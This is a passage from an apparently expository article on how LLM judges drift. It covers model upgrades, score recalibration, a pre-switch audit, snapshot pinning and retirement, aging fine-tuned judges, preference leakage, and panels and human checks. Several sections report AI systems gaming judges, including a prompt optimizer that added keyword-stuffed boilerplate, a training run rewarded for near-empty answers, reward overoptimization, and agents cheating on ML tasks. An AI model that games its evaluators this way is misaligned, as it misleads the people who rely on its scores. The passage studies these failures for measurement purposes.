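| Separation of clean from flawed anchors | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
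| Rank agreement between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Turnover in the top 30% | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The shifts are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. Kendall's τ measures rank agreement. It is 1 if both versions put every pair of proposals in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The change in Qwen comes closest to a uniform shift in scores. The new version was more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and on the pool, and the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version was also better at telling clean proposals from flawed ones. The old version, Qwen 3.5, had scored clean proposals too low, so some of the new leniency corrects that error.

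For Gemma, the average shift on the pool was small because large shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Zhang and Yang split the pool into thirds by the reviewers' overall scores. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and by 0.43 on the strongest. If an AI system's proposals improved from the level of the weakest third to that of the strongest, the measured gain would be about 1.2 standard deviations larger with Gemma 4 than with Gemma 3. The larger gain may well be more accurate, since Gemma 4's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. Replacing a judge can therefore make new scores incomparable with old ones even when the new judge is the best available.

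Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, so its scores barely distinguished between proposals, which the description "more lenient" leaves out. The problem arose when the model converted its assessment into a number. Every response in the researchers' check was readable, and the justifications were specific to each proposal. When the prompt asked for a list of defects and no score, the new version listed more defects for flawed proposals than for clean ones, which its predecessor had not done. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made no difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread, but the scores still varied much less than the old version's.

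The collapse was also specific to this kind of text. On 48 pieces of computer code, half with a planted bug, Mistral Small 3.2 spread its scores normally, although it was 0.79 standard deviations more lenient than its predecessor. A team that tested the new judge only on code would have missed the collapse.

Some of the turnover comes from noise in single scores, since even an unchanged judge does not pick the same top 30% twice. Two runs of Qwen 3.5 disagreed on 24% of the selection, and two runs of Mistral Small 3.1 on 38%. After subtracting this noise, Zhang and Yang attribute about 12 points of turnover to the upgrade for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Those calculations imply a total turnover of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, but their main results report 39% and 59%. With 86% of Mistral's pairs tied, the selection depends heavily on how the ranking breaks ties, so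 the 59% is much less reliable than the 93%.

To test whether the gap arises because newer versions know more about the field, the researchers gave both versions the same short list of facts about each proposal. This closed only 0.06 standard deviations of the gap, which could be chance, and lists of irrelevant facts did at least as well. The facts touched on only about 5% of the weaknesses reviewers had found, so the experiment is stronger evidence against missing background knowledge as the cause than against missing evidence about flaws. Lists of actual defects appeared to help at first, but the effect did not appear in a planned replication with Mistral.

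One clear shift towards leniency among the three upgrades is enough to refute the belief that newer judges are always stricter, though three upgrades are too few to show what usually happens. In Zhang and Yang's later tests of other judges, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's v4-pro was more lenient than the smaller v4-flash. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that all five judge upgrades in an essay-grading study changed severity, by up to 133 points on a 0–1,000 scale.

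### Can old scores be converted?

A team with thousands of old scores would rather convert them than regrade everything. It could have both judges score a sample of outputs, fit a rule that converts old scores to new ones, and apply that rule to the remaining old scores. The simplest rule adds a constant. A linear rule also stretches or compresses the scale: new score = γ × old score + δ. Monotone recalibration allows any rule that never reverses the order of two scores, which includes both of these and many curved rules.

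Zhang and Yang prove that, under their formula, a perfect monotone rule from old scores to new ones exists if the new weights are the old weights multiplied by a single positive number, which keeps the criteria's relative importance the same. The rule undoes the old *g*, subtracts the old offset, multiplies by that number, adds the new offset and applies the new *g*. If the relative weights have changed and the outputs are varied enough, some pairs of outputs must swap order, and no monotone rule can reproduce the swap.

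In the invented example, B's old score of 6.5 is above A's 6.0, so a monotone rule can't place B below A, as the new judge does. A non-monotone rule would also fail, because A and C both scored 6.0 under the old judge. Any rule that uses only the old score must convert them to the same number, but the new judge gives A 7.2 and C 6.0.

With real scores, conversion worked for averages at best. The researchers first fitted a linear rule on 24 anchors and required in advance that it remove at least two thirds of the average difference on other proposals. The rule failed this test for both Qwen and Gemma. Gemma 3 had scored all of its anchors between 6 and 8, and fitting the rule to that narrow range produced a slope of 2.5, which badly distorted scores elsewhere. Larger and more representative samples helped Qwen. With 80 proposals drawn at random from the pool, the rule typically removed 81%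 of the average difference for Qwen but only 25% for Gemma.

For individual proposals, even a linear rule fitted to the whole pool only slightly reduced the standard deviation of the differences between old and new scores, from 1.14 to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. When both Gemma versions scored the pool a second time, the differences between them largely recurred (correlation 0.81), so there was a stable pattern that the rule failed to capture. For Qwen the correlation was only 0.25, so most of the variation was noise, which no conversion could have removed.

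More elaborate conversion rules did not help with Gemma either. Zhang and Yang tried five kinds, each fitted on 40 anchors, and all of them predicted Gemma 4's scores less accurately than Gemma 3's unconverted scores did.

A team could therefore keep using a chart of average scores after a switch like Qwen's, if it fits the conversion on outputs similar to the ones it wants to convert. Monotone recalibration doesn't change a ranking, because the converted scores keep the old order. To learn how the new judge would rank the old outputs, the team has to rescore them with that judge.

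### A test before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge scores anything that matters. Both versions score the stored anchors, and the team asks three questions in this order:

1. **Has the new judge lost resolution?** If more than half of its scores have the same value, or its separation of clean from flawed anchors is below 0.30, the team should withhold it.
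2. **Has the order changed?** If the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second run, the team should rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge.
3. **Has the origin moved?** If the versions disagree on more than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions, the team should calibrate, which means fitting a conversion on the anchors.

The order prevents wasted effort. There is no point in calibrating to a judge that gives nearly everything the same mark, and calibration can't repair a changed ranking.

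The researchers chose the thresholds by convention and wrote them into a formal rule only after much of the data existed, so the rule's sensible verdicts on the three original upgrades are weak evidence for it. They then froze two of the thresholds, for separation and for disagreement on decisions, and tested them on commercial models.

On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 but still distinguished clean proposals from flawed ones well. The two versions disagreed on 12.5% of decisions, so the rule called for calibration. A larger check on 220 pool proposals supported that verdict. Disagreement there was 33%, and a conversion fitted on the anchors cut it to 19%, although the researchers made this last comparison only after seeing the results of their planned tests. The shift on the pool was 0.73 standard deviations, larger than on the anchors, whereas Gemma's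 anchors had overstated its shift. The rule also called for calibration when DeepSeek's v4-pro replaced v4-flash, but nobody checked that verdict on the pool.

Neither check used the question about order, which would have changed the advice for the GPT pair. The two versions' rankings of the anchors agreed at τ = 0.85, while repeated runs of a single version agreed at 0.89 for GPT-5.4 and 0.92 for GPT-5.5. Under the rule as written, a team should have rescored its old outputs instead of calibrating. The Qwen upgrade fails the same test, even though Zhang and Yang treat it as mainly a change of origin. Rank agreement between versions fell below both repeat-run figures in all four upgrades where they measured it, so the rule, applied strictly, would seldom lead to calibration. It needs a margin that separates a trivial loss of agreement from one that would alter decisions.

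Other parts of the audit are more reliable. About 24 anchors were enough to reach the same verdict on healthy judges as the full set, provided they were chosen to include both clean and flawed proposals. Of the random sets of eight anchors, 62% could not be used to compare clean with flawed proposals. The share of identical scores was the most dependable sign of a collapse. Mistral Small 3.2's separation was so close to the threshold that a test of separation alone would have passed the judge in about half of the resampled anchor sets.

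The audit has not been tested on a switch to a different developer's model, where it could be needed more. When Zhang and Yang compared judges from different model families on the same pool, turnover in the top 30% ranged from 40% to 77%.

### Is the newer judge more accurate?

Replacing a judge might be worth the disruption if each new judge were clearly better than the last. Yang and colleagues tested this on sets of answers that people had already judged. They compared four Qwen3 models of increasing size, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. For each pair of consecutive judges, they counted the questions that only the earlier judge got right and those that only the later judge got right. If the two counts are close, any difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

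They made 18 such comparisons, covering six upgrade steps on three collections. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters produced a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, on two of the three collections. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%, but the smaller judge had scored below the 50% expected from guessing. No MiniMax release differed from its predecessor by more than 2.2 points. On the PandaLM collection, the largest Qwen3 model (76.9%) did no better than the smallest (77.9%).

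These results show that a higher version number is poor evidence of a more accurate judge. They don't prove that the MiniMax releases were equivalent, because collections of 419 to 1,997 questions can miss small gains. Position bias didn't fall steadily across releases either. When the two answers swapped places, MiniMax-M2.7, the newest release, changed its verdict in 14.7% of cases, the highest rate of the four. That was still far below the smallest Qwen3 model's rate of 32%.

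Many verdicts can also change when a new judge is as accurate as the old one. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, upgraded the model behind a judge, kept the prompts fixed, and counted the verdicts that changed. The judges rated how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite matched the human ratings more often than version 3.1, but 5.7% of the verdicts still went from right to wrong. Only 2.3% did so in the upgrade from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

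The upgrade from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini overturned far more correct verdicts. With a prompt that asks directly for a rating, exact agreement with the human ratings fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one collection of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. About 28% of all verdicts went from right to wrong, nearly half of those GPT-4o mini had got right. With a second prompt, which has the judge check the passage against a list of questions, the same upgrade raised agreement on the first collection from 39.0% to 45.1%. Whether GPT-5 mini is the better judge therefore depends on the prompt, so a team that validated its prompt with one version has to validate it again with the next.

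### Snapshots, aliases and retired judges

A team can audit a change of judge only if it knows the change happened. Many teams use a vendor-hosted judge, which they select by sending a model name with each request. The name may refer to a dated snapshot, like those in the Arena study, or it may be an alias, which the vendor can redirect to a newer version without any change to the team's code. OpenAI's *Changelog* records such a move on 24 November 2026 for the alias chat-latest. According to Google's *model versions*, its auto-updated aliases switch to the latest stable Gemini model. A name without a date can also refer to a snapshot, as Anthropic states for names such as claude-sonnet-4-6.

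Pinning a judge, which means requesting a snapshot instead of an alias, fixes the model's weights but not the system around them. Anthropic warns that updates to its routing, safety classifiers or sampling can slightly change a model's behaviour under the same name. A pinned judge can also give different answers to the same request. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent 100 ranking requests to a dated snapshot and sent identical requests the next day. The ranking differed for 22 of them, although all the returned version information was unchanged. In follow-up runs, rankings differed about as often within a day as between days, so the differences look like noise rather than a hidden update.

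Zhu and Zhang want every evaluation to report how firmly it fixed its judge, and they distinguish three levels:

| What the team fixed | What it can claim |
|---|---|
| Only the model's name | The results describe the judge during that period |
| A vendor's snapshot | The weights stayed the same, but behaviour may vary |
| Its own copy of the weights, with fixed software and hardware | Scores should be highly repeatable, which the team still has to check |

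In a single test of a self-hosted judge, repeated requests produced the same ranking in 98.7% of comparisons when the server was quiet, but in only 89.3% when it was busy.

Pinning a snapshot works only until the vendor withdraws it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, after which requests to that model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on 30 November 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies. It preserves the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own retirement dates. Sunkavalli, who used judges through Bedrock, lost access to one partway through the study.

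OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it gave only three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. By that date, OpenAI will have shut down three of the four GPT Mini judges that Yu and colleagues compared. Anyone who has kept the model files can still run the open-weight judges in Zhang and Yang's study.

Even when a judge remains available, a team may lose the settings it used. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature setting, so a team that adopts it can't exactly reproduce an older judging procedure that set one.

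Some evaluations plan for judge changes. *ROSE* (2026), an LLM-based measure for systems that turn plain questions into database queries, labels every score with the judge's name and release month, such as o3-2504. Old scores keep their label when the judge changes. A new judge replaces the old one only if it agrees better with a validation set on all four statistics in ROSE's policy. The labels help readers avoid mixing scores from different judges, but they do not put those scores on one scale. OpenAI is due to shut down o3, the judge in that example, on 11 December 2026.

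OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching. The notice period is also an evaluation team's last chance to run a full crossed comparison, in which both judges score outputs from both the old and new models.

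## Does keeping the same LLM judge solve the problem?

A team that runs its own copy of an open-weight judge never has to replace it and has almost no evaluator drift. Keeping the same judge removes a large source of variation in scores. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) uses one fixed judge because the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 59.6% to 69.2% depending on which model acted as judge.

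However, a frozen judge keeps any bias that depends on the outputs, such as a preference for long answers, and every new model brings new outputs. If *e* is the judge's error on an output, meaning the score it gives minus the score the output deserves, then

measured gain = real gain + (average *e* on the new outputs − average *e* on the old outputs)

If the judge scores the old model's answers 2 points too low on average and the new model's answers 6 points too low, a real gain of 10 points appears as a gain of 6.

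The judge's average error can change because the new answers are harder to judge, because the new model learned from text that the judge or a related model wrote, or because the developer used the judge's scores to train or select the new model.

### Judges trained on older answers

Many judges are fine-tuned, meaning a developer has trained them further on examples of good judgments. Those examples contain answers from the models available at the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such judges evaluate answers from better models.

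They treated new questions and new responses as separate changes. To vary the responses, they collected answers from nine open-weight models. The weaker and mostly older models solved 17–26% of a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the stronger ones solved 42–50%. Each test item paired a correct answer with a wrong one from the same model, so the judge could not rely on differences in style between models. A judge earned credit only if it picked the correct answer both when it came first and when it came second. The test sets built from the weaker and stronger models' answers used the same questions.

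The researchers then trained one judge on the weaker models' answers and another on the stronger models' answers. These are the results for the largest judge, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, with one of the three training methods:

| | Accuracy on weaker models' answers | Accuracy on stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on weaker models' answers | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Judge trained on stronger models' answers | 66.3% | 69.7% |

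Future-proofing is the change along the first row, which shows how well an old judge handles new models' answers. Here it is −3.2 points. Across three base models and three training methods, it ranged from −0.9 to −6.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many fields, the losses were only 0.1 to 1.8 points. Backward compatibility is the change down the first column, which shows how well a new judge handles old answers. It ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points on the mathematics problems. Old judges therefore had more trouble with new answers than new judges had with old ones.

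Outdated training is only part of the cause. The three base models were already 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on the stronger models' answers before Singh and colleagues trained them as judges. Better models' mistakes may be harder to spot, in which case a general-purpose judge that a team has prompted but not trained would also lose accuracy.

Unfamiliar questions often caused larger losses in accuracy. Judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on mathematics questions absent from their training than on new answers to questions they had trained on. A team that keeps its judge but regularly replaces its test questions could therefore make the judge less reliable.

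Giving the old judge extra training is a compromise between freezing and replacing it, but in Singh and colleagues' experiments it helped less than training a new judge. The extra training raised accuracy on the stronger models' answers by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points for the three judges, while training from scratch on such answers raised it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points. These accuracies, from their own table, don't support their claim that extra training removes most of the advantage of training a new judge on the stronger answers.

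These experiments measure how often a judge is wrong. They don't show whether its errors would raise or lower a new model's score, because both answers in each pair came from the same model.

### Judges weaker than the models they score

Errors that mostly go in one direction can hide real progress. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, studied Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems. It comes with its own judge, Omni-Judge, a low-cost model trained to decide whether a final answer matches the reference answer. The researchers set aside problems that this method cannot grade, such as proofs, and had two judges score the same five models' answers to the remaining 4,181:

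| | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 |

A team that moved from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro and kept Omni-Judge as its judge would have seen no improvement, whereas judging with GPT-5 mini shows a gain of 5.4 points.

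Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers to find out which judge was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where the problem and answer key were sound. Its error was usually to reject a correct answer written in a different form from the key's. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the key had 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number.

The mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, so the evidence that GPT-5 mini judged Gemini's answers correctly is indirect. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 come from the same developer, but the switch to GPT-5 mini helped Gemini far more than it helped GPT-5, so bias towards its own model family is an unlikely explanation.

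The gap between the judges also depended on difficulty. For Gemini 3 Pro, Omni-Judge's score was 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini's on the easiest quarter of problems and 12.0 points lower on the hardest. For Kimi K2 Thinking, it was 1.5 points lower on the easiest quarter but 3.9 points higher on the hardest. These differences cancel out in the totals, which are nearly equal.

Once models solve most of the easy problems, further progress has to come from the hard ones, where a weak judge makes more errors. If a judge rejects 15% of the correct answers to hard problems, even a perfect model scores only 85% on them. People may then conclude that the models have stopped improving.

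A stronger judge does not fix every such error. Ballon and colleagues found 61 problems that had originally come with an image. For 28 of them, GPT-5 correctly answered that it did not have enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 answers wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. With either judge, a new model that more often admits information is missing would gain almost nothing and could score lower than one that guesses.

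Strong general-purpose judges may become outdated more slowly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an experiment that used LLM judges to help predict the performance of 16 models from the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The candidate judges were typically the three strongest models from an earlier half-year. Switching between them changed the squared prediction error by a median of 0.30, while pairwise judging beat absolute scoring by a median of 0.78. A somewhat older judge can therefore still help compare newer models, although the experiment did not test judges that were several generations behind.

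### Small gains between similar models

Successive versions of a model are often close in quality, and LLM judges are least reliable on such pairs. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) compared eight automatic evaluations, including the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0, with Chatbot Arena's May 2024 ranking. AlpacaEval's judge compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, an early preview of GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its win rate.

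Across all pairs of models, this evaluation agreed well with the human ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.869. τ fell to 0.730 for pairs whose scores differed by less than 10 points, and to 0.196 for pairs less than 2 points apart. Xu and colleagues chose 2 points because recent papers typically report improvements of about that size. If there are no ties, the two rankings put 93% of all pairs in the same order, but only 60% of pairs less than 2 points apart, compared with 50% for guessing.

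Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because any noisy measure has trouble ordering models that are nearly equal, and the human ranking also contains errors for such models. The result means that a 2-point gain on this benchmark is weak evidence of progress, even though the benchmark agrees closely with people overall. It does not show that the judge favours newer models.

The fixed opponent also becomes outdated. If it is much better than two models, it beats both almost every time, so both score close to zero. Once both models are much better than the opponent, both score close to 100%. In either case, the scores will not show which model is better, even if the judge assesses every answer correctly.

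This happens with human judges too. Xu and colleagues took real votes from Chatbot Arena and ranked the models using only their matches against one opponent. Agreement with the official ranking was only τ = 0.40 to 0.58, depending on the opponent. Of the ten opponents they tried, the GPT-4 preview that AlpacaEval uses gave the lowest agreement.

Using several opponents can help. The benchmark WildBench averages results against three. For pairs of models less than 2 points apart, this gave a τ of 0.455, while no single opponent gave a τ above 0.00. These figures come from only 21 models, and three opponents require three times as many comparisons. When the researchers spread AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons over several opponents, the ranking did not consistently improve.

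### Models that learned from the judge's text

A new model can also gain points because it has learned to write like the judge. Developers often train models on text that another model wrote, because such text is cheap. If that other model, or a related one, later acts as the judge, it tends to give higher scores to the familiar style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this form of judge contamination.

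They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, and called these copies students. The students then competed in pairs, with their teachers as judges. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the contest between the GPT-4o student and the Gemini student went like this:

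| Judge | Wins for the GPT-4o student | Wins for the Gemini student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Suppose that the Gemini student is a company's old model and the GPT-4o student is its new one. The company would conclude that the new model is better if GPT-4o is its permanent judge, but much worse if Gemini is, even though neither judge changes and both judge the same answers.

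Li and colleagues summarize such a table with a preference leakage score. For each student, they average its win rates under the two judges, then calculate by what percentage its win rate under its own teacher exceeds that average. The GPT-4o student's average is 45.95%, and its win rate under its own teacher, 55.1%, is 19.9% higher. The same calculation gives 16.9% for the Gemini student. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%.

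The researchers distinguish three ties between the judge and the model that wrote the training data. They may be the same model, one may have inherited from the other by training on it or its outputs, or they may belong to the same family. Closer ties generally produced higher scores, averaged here over AlpacaEval 2.0 and another benchmark, Arena-Hard:

| Tie between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
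|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts at both stages of training | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiments, a student of the judge wrote the training data for a second student. The judge's preference for its own style was almost as strong after this extra step. A developer can therefore contaminate a comparison without using the judge's own text.

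The effect was not universal. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the leakage score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with larger Qwen students. This might mean that neither judge favoured its own student. But the score measures only differences between the two judges, so it would also be near zero if both favoured the same style equally.

Style and formatting seem to account for much of the leakage. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralize their style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Mathematics questions showed the least leakage, while programming and writing showed more. Judges did no better than guessing when asked whether they recognized their own student's answers, so asking them is no use. The answers did contain stylistic traces, since a simple classifier could tell the three students' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy.

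Self-preference, in which a judge favours its own answers, is the more direct bias. It can also distort tests of judges. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, used GPT-5.5 to generate and check the test conversations, and notes that GPT-5.5's own results as a judge are strongly biased by self-preference.

Preference leakage distorts a comparison over time when the new model is more closely tied to the judge than the old one was, for example because its training data contains more text generated by the judge. Li and colleagues found that leakage grew with the share of such text and had no minimum threshold. Since most developers don't disclose their training data, outsiders usually can't tell whether the tie has changed.

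### Optimizing against the judge

Errors also build up when a developer uses the judge's scores to decide which version of a model to keep. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a prompt. Their true quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's errors vary by the same amount, independently of quality. The top-scoring version will on average score about 7 points above the mean. Only half of that lead is real, because choosing the highest score selects for errors in a version's favour as much as for quality.

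If those errors were random noise, running the judge a second time would expose them, and the advantage would shrink to about 3.5 points. But if they reflect a consistent bias in the judge, a frozen judge will repeat them, and the 7-point advantage will look reliable.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models to get high scores from an automatic scorer and tracked the models' scores from a second scorer that stood in for human preferences. As training continued, the first score kept rising while the second peaked and then fell.

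Li and colleagues found a milder version in an experiment that first trained students on human-written answers. Each teacher then chose the better of two answers to each prompt, and the students learned from these choices instead of imitating the teacher's text. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation. Part of what the students learned therefore appealed specifically to the judge that trained them. The experiment compares one LLM judge with another, so it does not show how much of the improvement people would have noticed.

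Optimization can also raise scores without improving the output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically rewrote an AI agent's prompt to raise its score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the system added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The score rose, although the passage added no meaning. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed into nearly empty answers, which the judge kept rewarding.

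A research field can optimize for a judge's scores even if no one trains a model on them. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization, a common way to train chatbots, report only AlpacaEval results. If researchers publish the methods that do well on AlpacaEval and abandon the others, they select for the judge's biases as well as for quality.

### Panels of judges

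A panel of judges from different families reduces any bias that only one of them has. If one of three judges scores a new model 6 points too high, the average of the three is only 2 points too high, but it is still 6 points too high if all three make the same error.

*k* judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ reduce the variance of the error only as much as this many independent judges would:

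k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

Results from *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, suggest that the correlation can be high. In 93.6% of runs, the two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on whether the agent had cheated. On 25 deliberately difficult cases that humans also judged, each model matched the human verdict in 19 (76.0%). The models agreed with each other in 23 of the 25 cases, and their shared verdict matched the human one in 18 of those 23 (78.3%).

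If the judges had made their errors independently, a shared verdict would have been right about 91% of the time. The counts imply that each judge made six errors, five of which they shared. Their errors therefore had a correlation of about 0.78, making the two judges equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. The sample is tiny and consists of hard cases, so the correlation could be lower on ordinary material, but new models are likely to produce hard cases.

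LLM judges can agree because they reward the same superficial features. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) attributes part of their agreement to this, and adds that giving them all the same scoring rubric can inflate agreement further. Companies also train models on text from several other companies' models, so a new model may have learned from every judge on the panel.

A panel therefore helps most when one judge is related to the new model, provided that the team reports each judge's result separately. If the gain is 8 points under the related judge and 1 or 2 under the others, the average hides this difference, which is the most useful information. A panel helps less with aging judges, because all of them may struggle with the same new answers.

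### A second judge kept apart

A team can also keep a second judge that nobody uses for training or for choosing between versions. If scores rise by 9 points with the first judge but only 3 with the second, the team has reason to suspect it has optimized for the first judge's errors. The second judge could also be less sensitive to real improvements, so the team should read some of the answers on which the two disagree.

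*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a judge on the answers most likely to be false gains. It selects the cases in which the trained model's answer gets a higher training score than the answer the model gave before reinforcement learning. A separate judge that was not used in training then checks whether the higher-rated answer is a hack, such as a generic reply or an unnecessary refusal. This shows how much of the apparent improvement comes from exploiting the scoring.

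Checking gains with a second judge works only to the extent that the two judges make different errors. If both score long, confident answers too highly, the second will confirm false gains from the first. A second judge from the same family as the first is therefore a poor choice. The second judge also becomes less useful over time if a team discards every version it scores poorly, because the team is then optimizing against that judge too.

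### Checks by people

Human labels on a sample of outputs can reveal errors that all LLM judges share, but only if the sample includes answers from the new model. A judge that agrees with humans on old material may not agree with them on new material. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge until it matched human labels in 80% of cases on a small subset of their test material. On the full set, it matched them in only 51.9% of cases.

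The check should also compare the judge's individual verdicts with people's. A judge can rank systems in the same order as people do while often disagreeing with them about particular answers, because errors cancel in the averages. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends using agreement on individual labels to test whether a judge will remain valid for future systems.

Even that agreement rate may not show whether the judge favours one model. Suppose people and the judge compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one from the old model and one from the new, and disagree on 20 pairs. If 10 of the judge's errors favour each model, they cancel out. If 18 favour the new model and 2 the old, the judge's win rate for the new model is 16 points too high. The agreement rate is 80% in both cases, so the team has to count the errors in each direction.

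Li and colleagues used a measure of this kind on comparisons that people had already judged. The measure is the rate of errors in the related model's favour minus the rate of errors against it, so 0 means no bias. GPT-4 scored 17.8 when judging models that had learned from its outputs. It scored 18.3 when instructed to be impartial, while a correction estimated from separate cases reduced the score to 7.3.

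Human checks need more labels than teams may expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to 70%, a team needs about 290 labelled outputs at each date. Human raters can also make the same errors as the judge. A hurried rater may reward length and polish, as the judge does, and so confirm a false gain. To avoid this, the team needs raters with enough time and expertise to check whether the answers are correct.

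## How far can changed prompts, answer keys and test questions move a score?

Editing the prompt, scoring code, answer key or questions can change scores even when the raters or judge model stay the same. Teams often treat these edits as routine maintenance, but some change scores as much as switching to a new judge does.

### Rewording the judge's prompt

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had language models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. Each model rated papers from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. The prompt contained a sentence warning that the conference does not accept most submissions and that the reviewer should neither inflate nor deflate its scores. Guo tried deleting that sentence, replacing it with a statement that about 30% of submissions get in, and shortening the system prompt (the standing instructions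 that the software sends first) to one line. Two versions of Claude Opus accepted these shares of up to 24 papers:

| Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 12% |
| Warning deleted | 95% | 21% |
| Warning replaced by the 30% rate | 92% | 12% |
| One-line system prompt | 57% | 12% |

Each paper counts for about 4 points here, and repeating the original prompt changed the verdict on one paper for each version, so the smallest differences could be noise. But deleting the warning also led two Gemini models to give more favorable verdicts, and the four increases ranged from 8 to 21 points.

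Telling the models the acceptance rate did not bring either version near 30%. The one-line system prompt lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate by 25 points but changed none of Opus 5.5's 24 ratings. A team therefore can't measure the effect of a prompt edit once and subtract it from all later scores, because the next judge may react differently. The original system prompt came with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an update to such a tool could change a judge's instructions without the team editing anything.

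Even so, the choice of version mattered more than the wording. No edit changed either version's ratings by more than 25 points, while the versions differed by at least 43 points on the papers both had rated.

*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* (Zhu, 2026), a workshop paper, reports a far larger jump in a small experiment. Zhu saved eight answers from Google's Gemini and had ChatGPT score them with three versions of a judge prompt. The average score was 0.0 out of 10 with the first version, 8.0 with the second and 10.0 with the third. ChatGPT marked all eight answers as breaking the required three-section format with the first prompt, and none with the other two.

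Eight answers are too few to show how often this happens, but they cast doubt on another of Zhu's results. When the instructions to the answering models became less explicit, format failures rose from 8 of 48 answers to 34 of 48, and the average score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. If the judge used the first prompt for those counts, as seems likely, eight of the 34 failures disappear with a different judge prompt. A few lines of code could check for the three sections and would give the same result every time.

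Rewording can also at least partly repair a judge, as it did for the Mistral judge that had given nearly every proposal the same score.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

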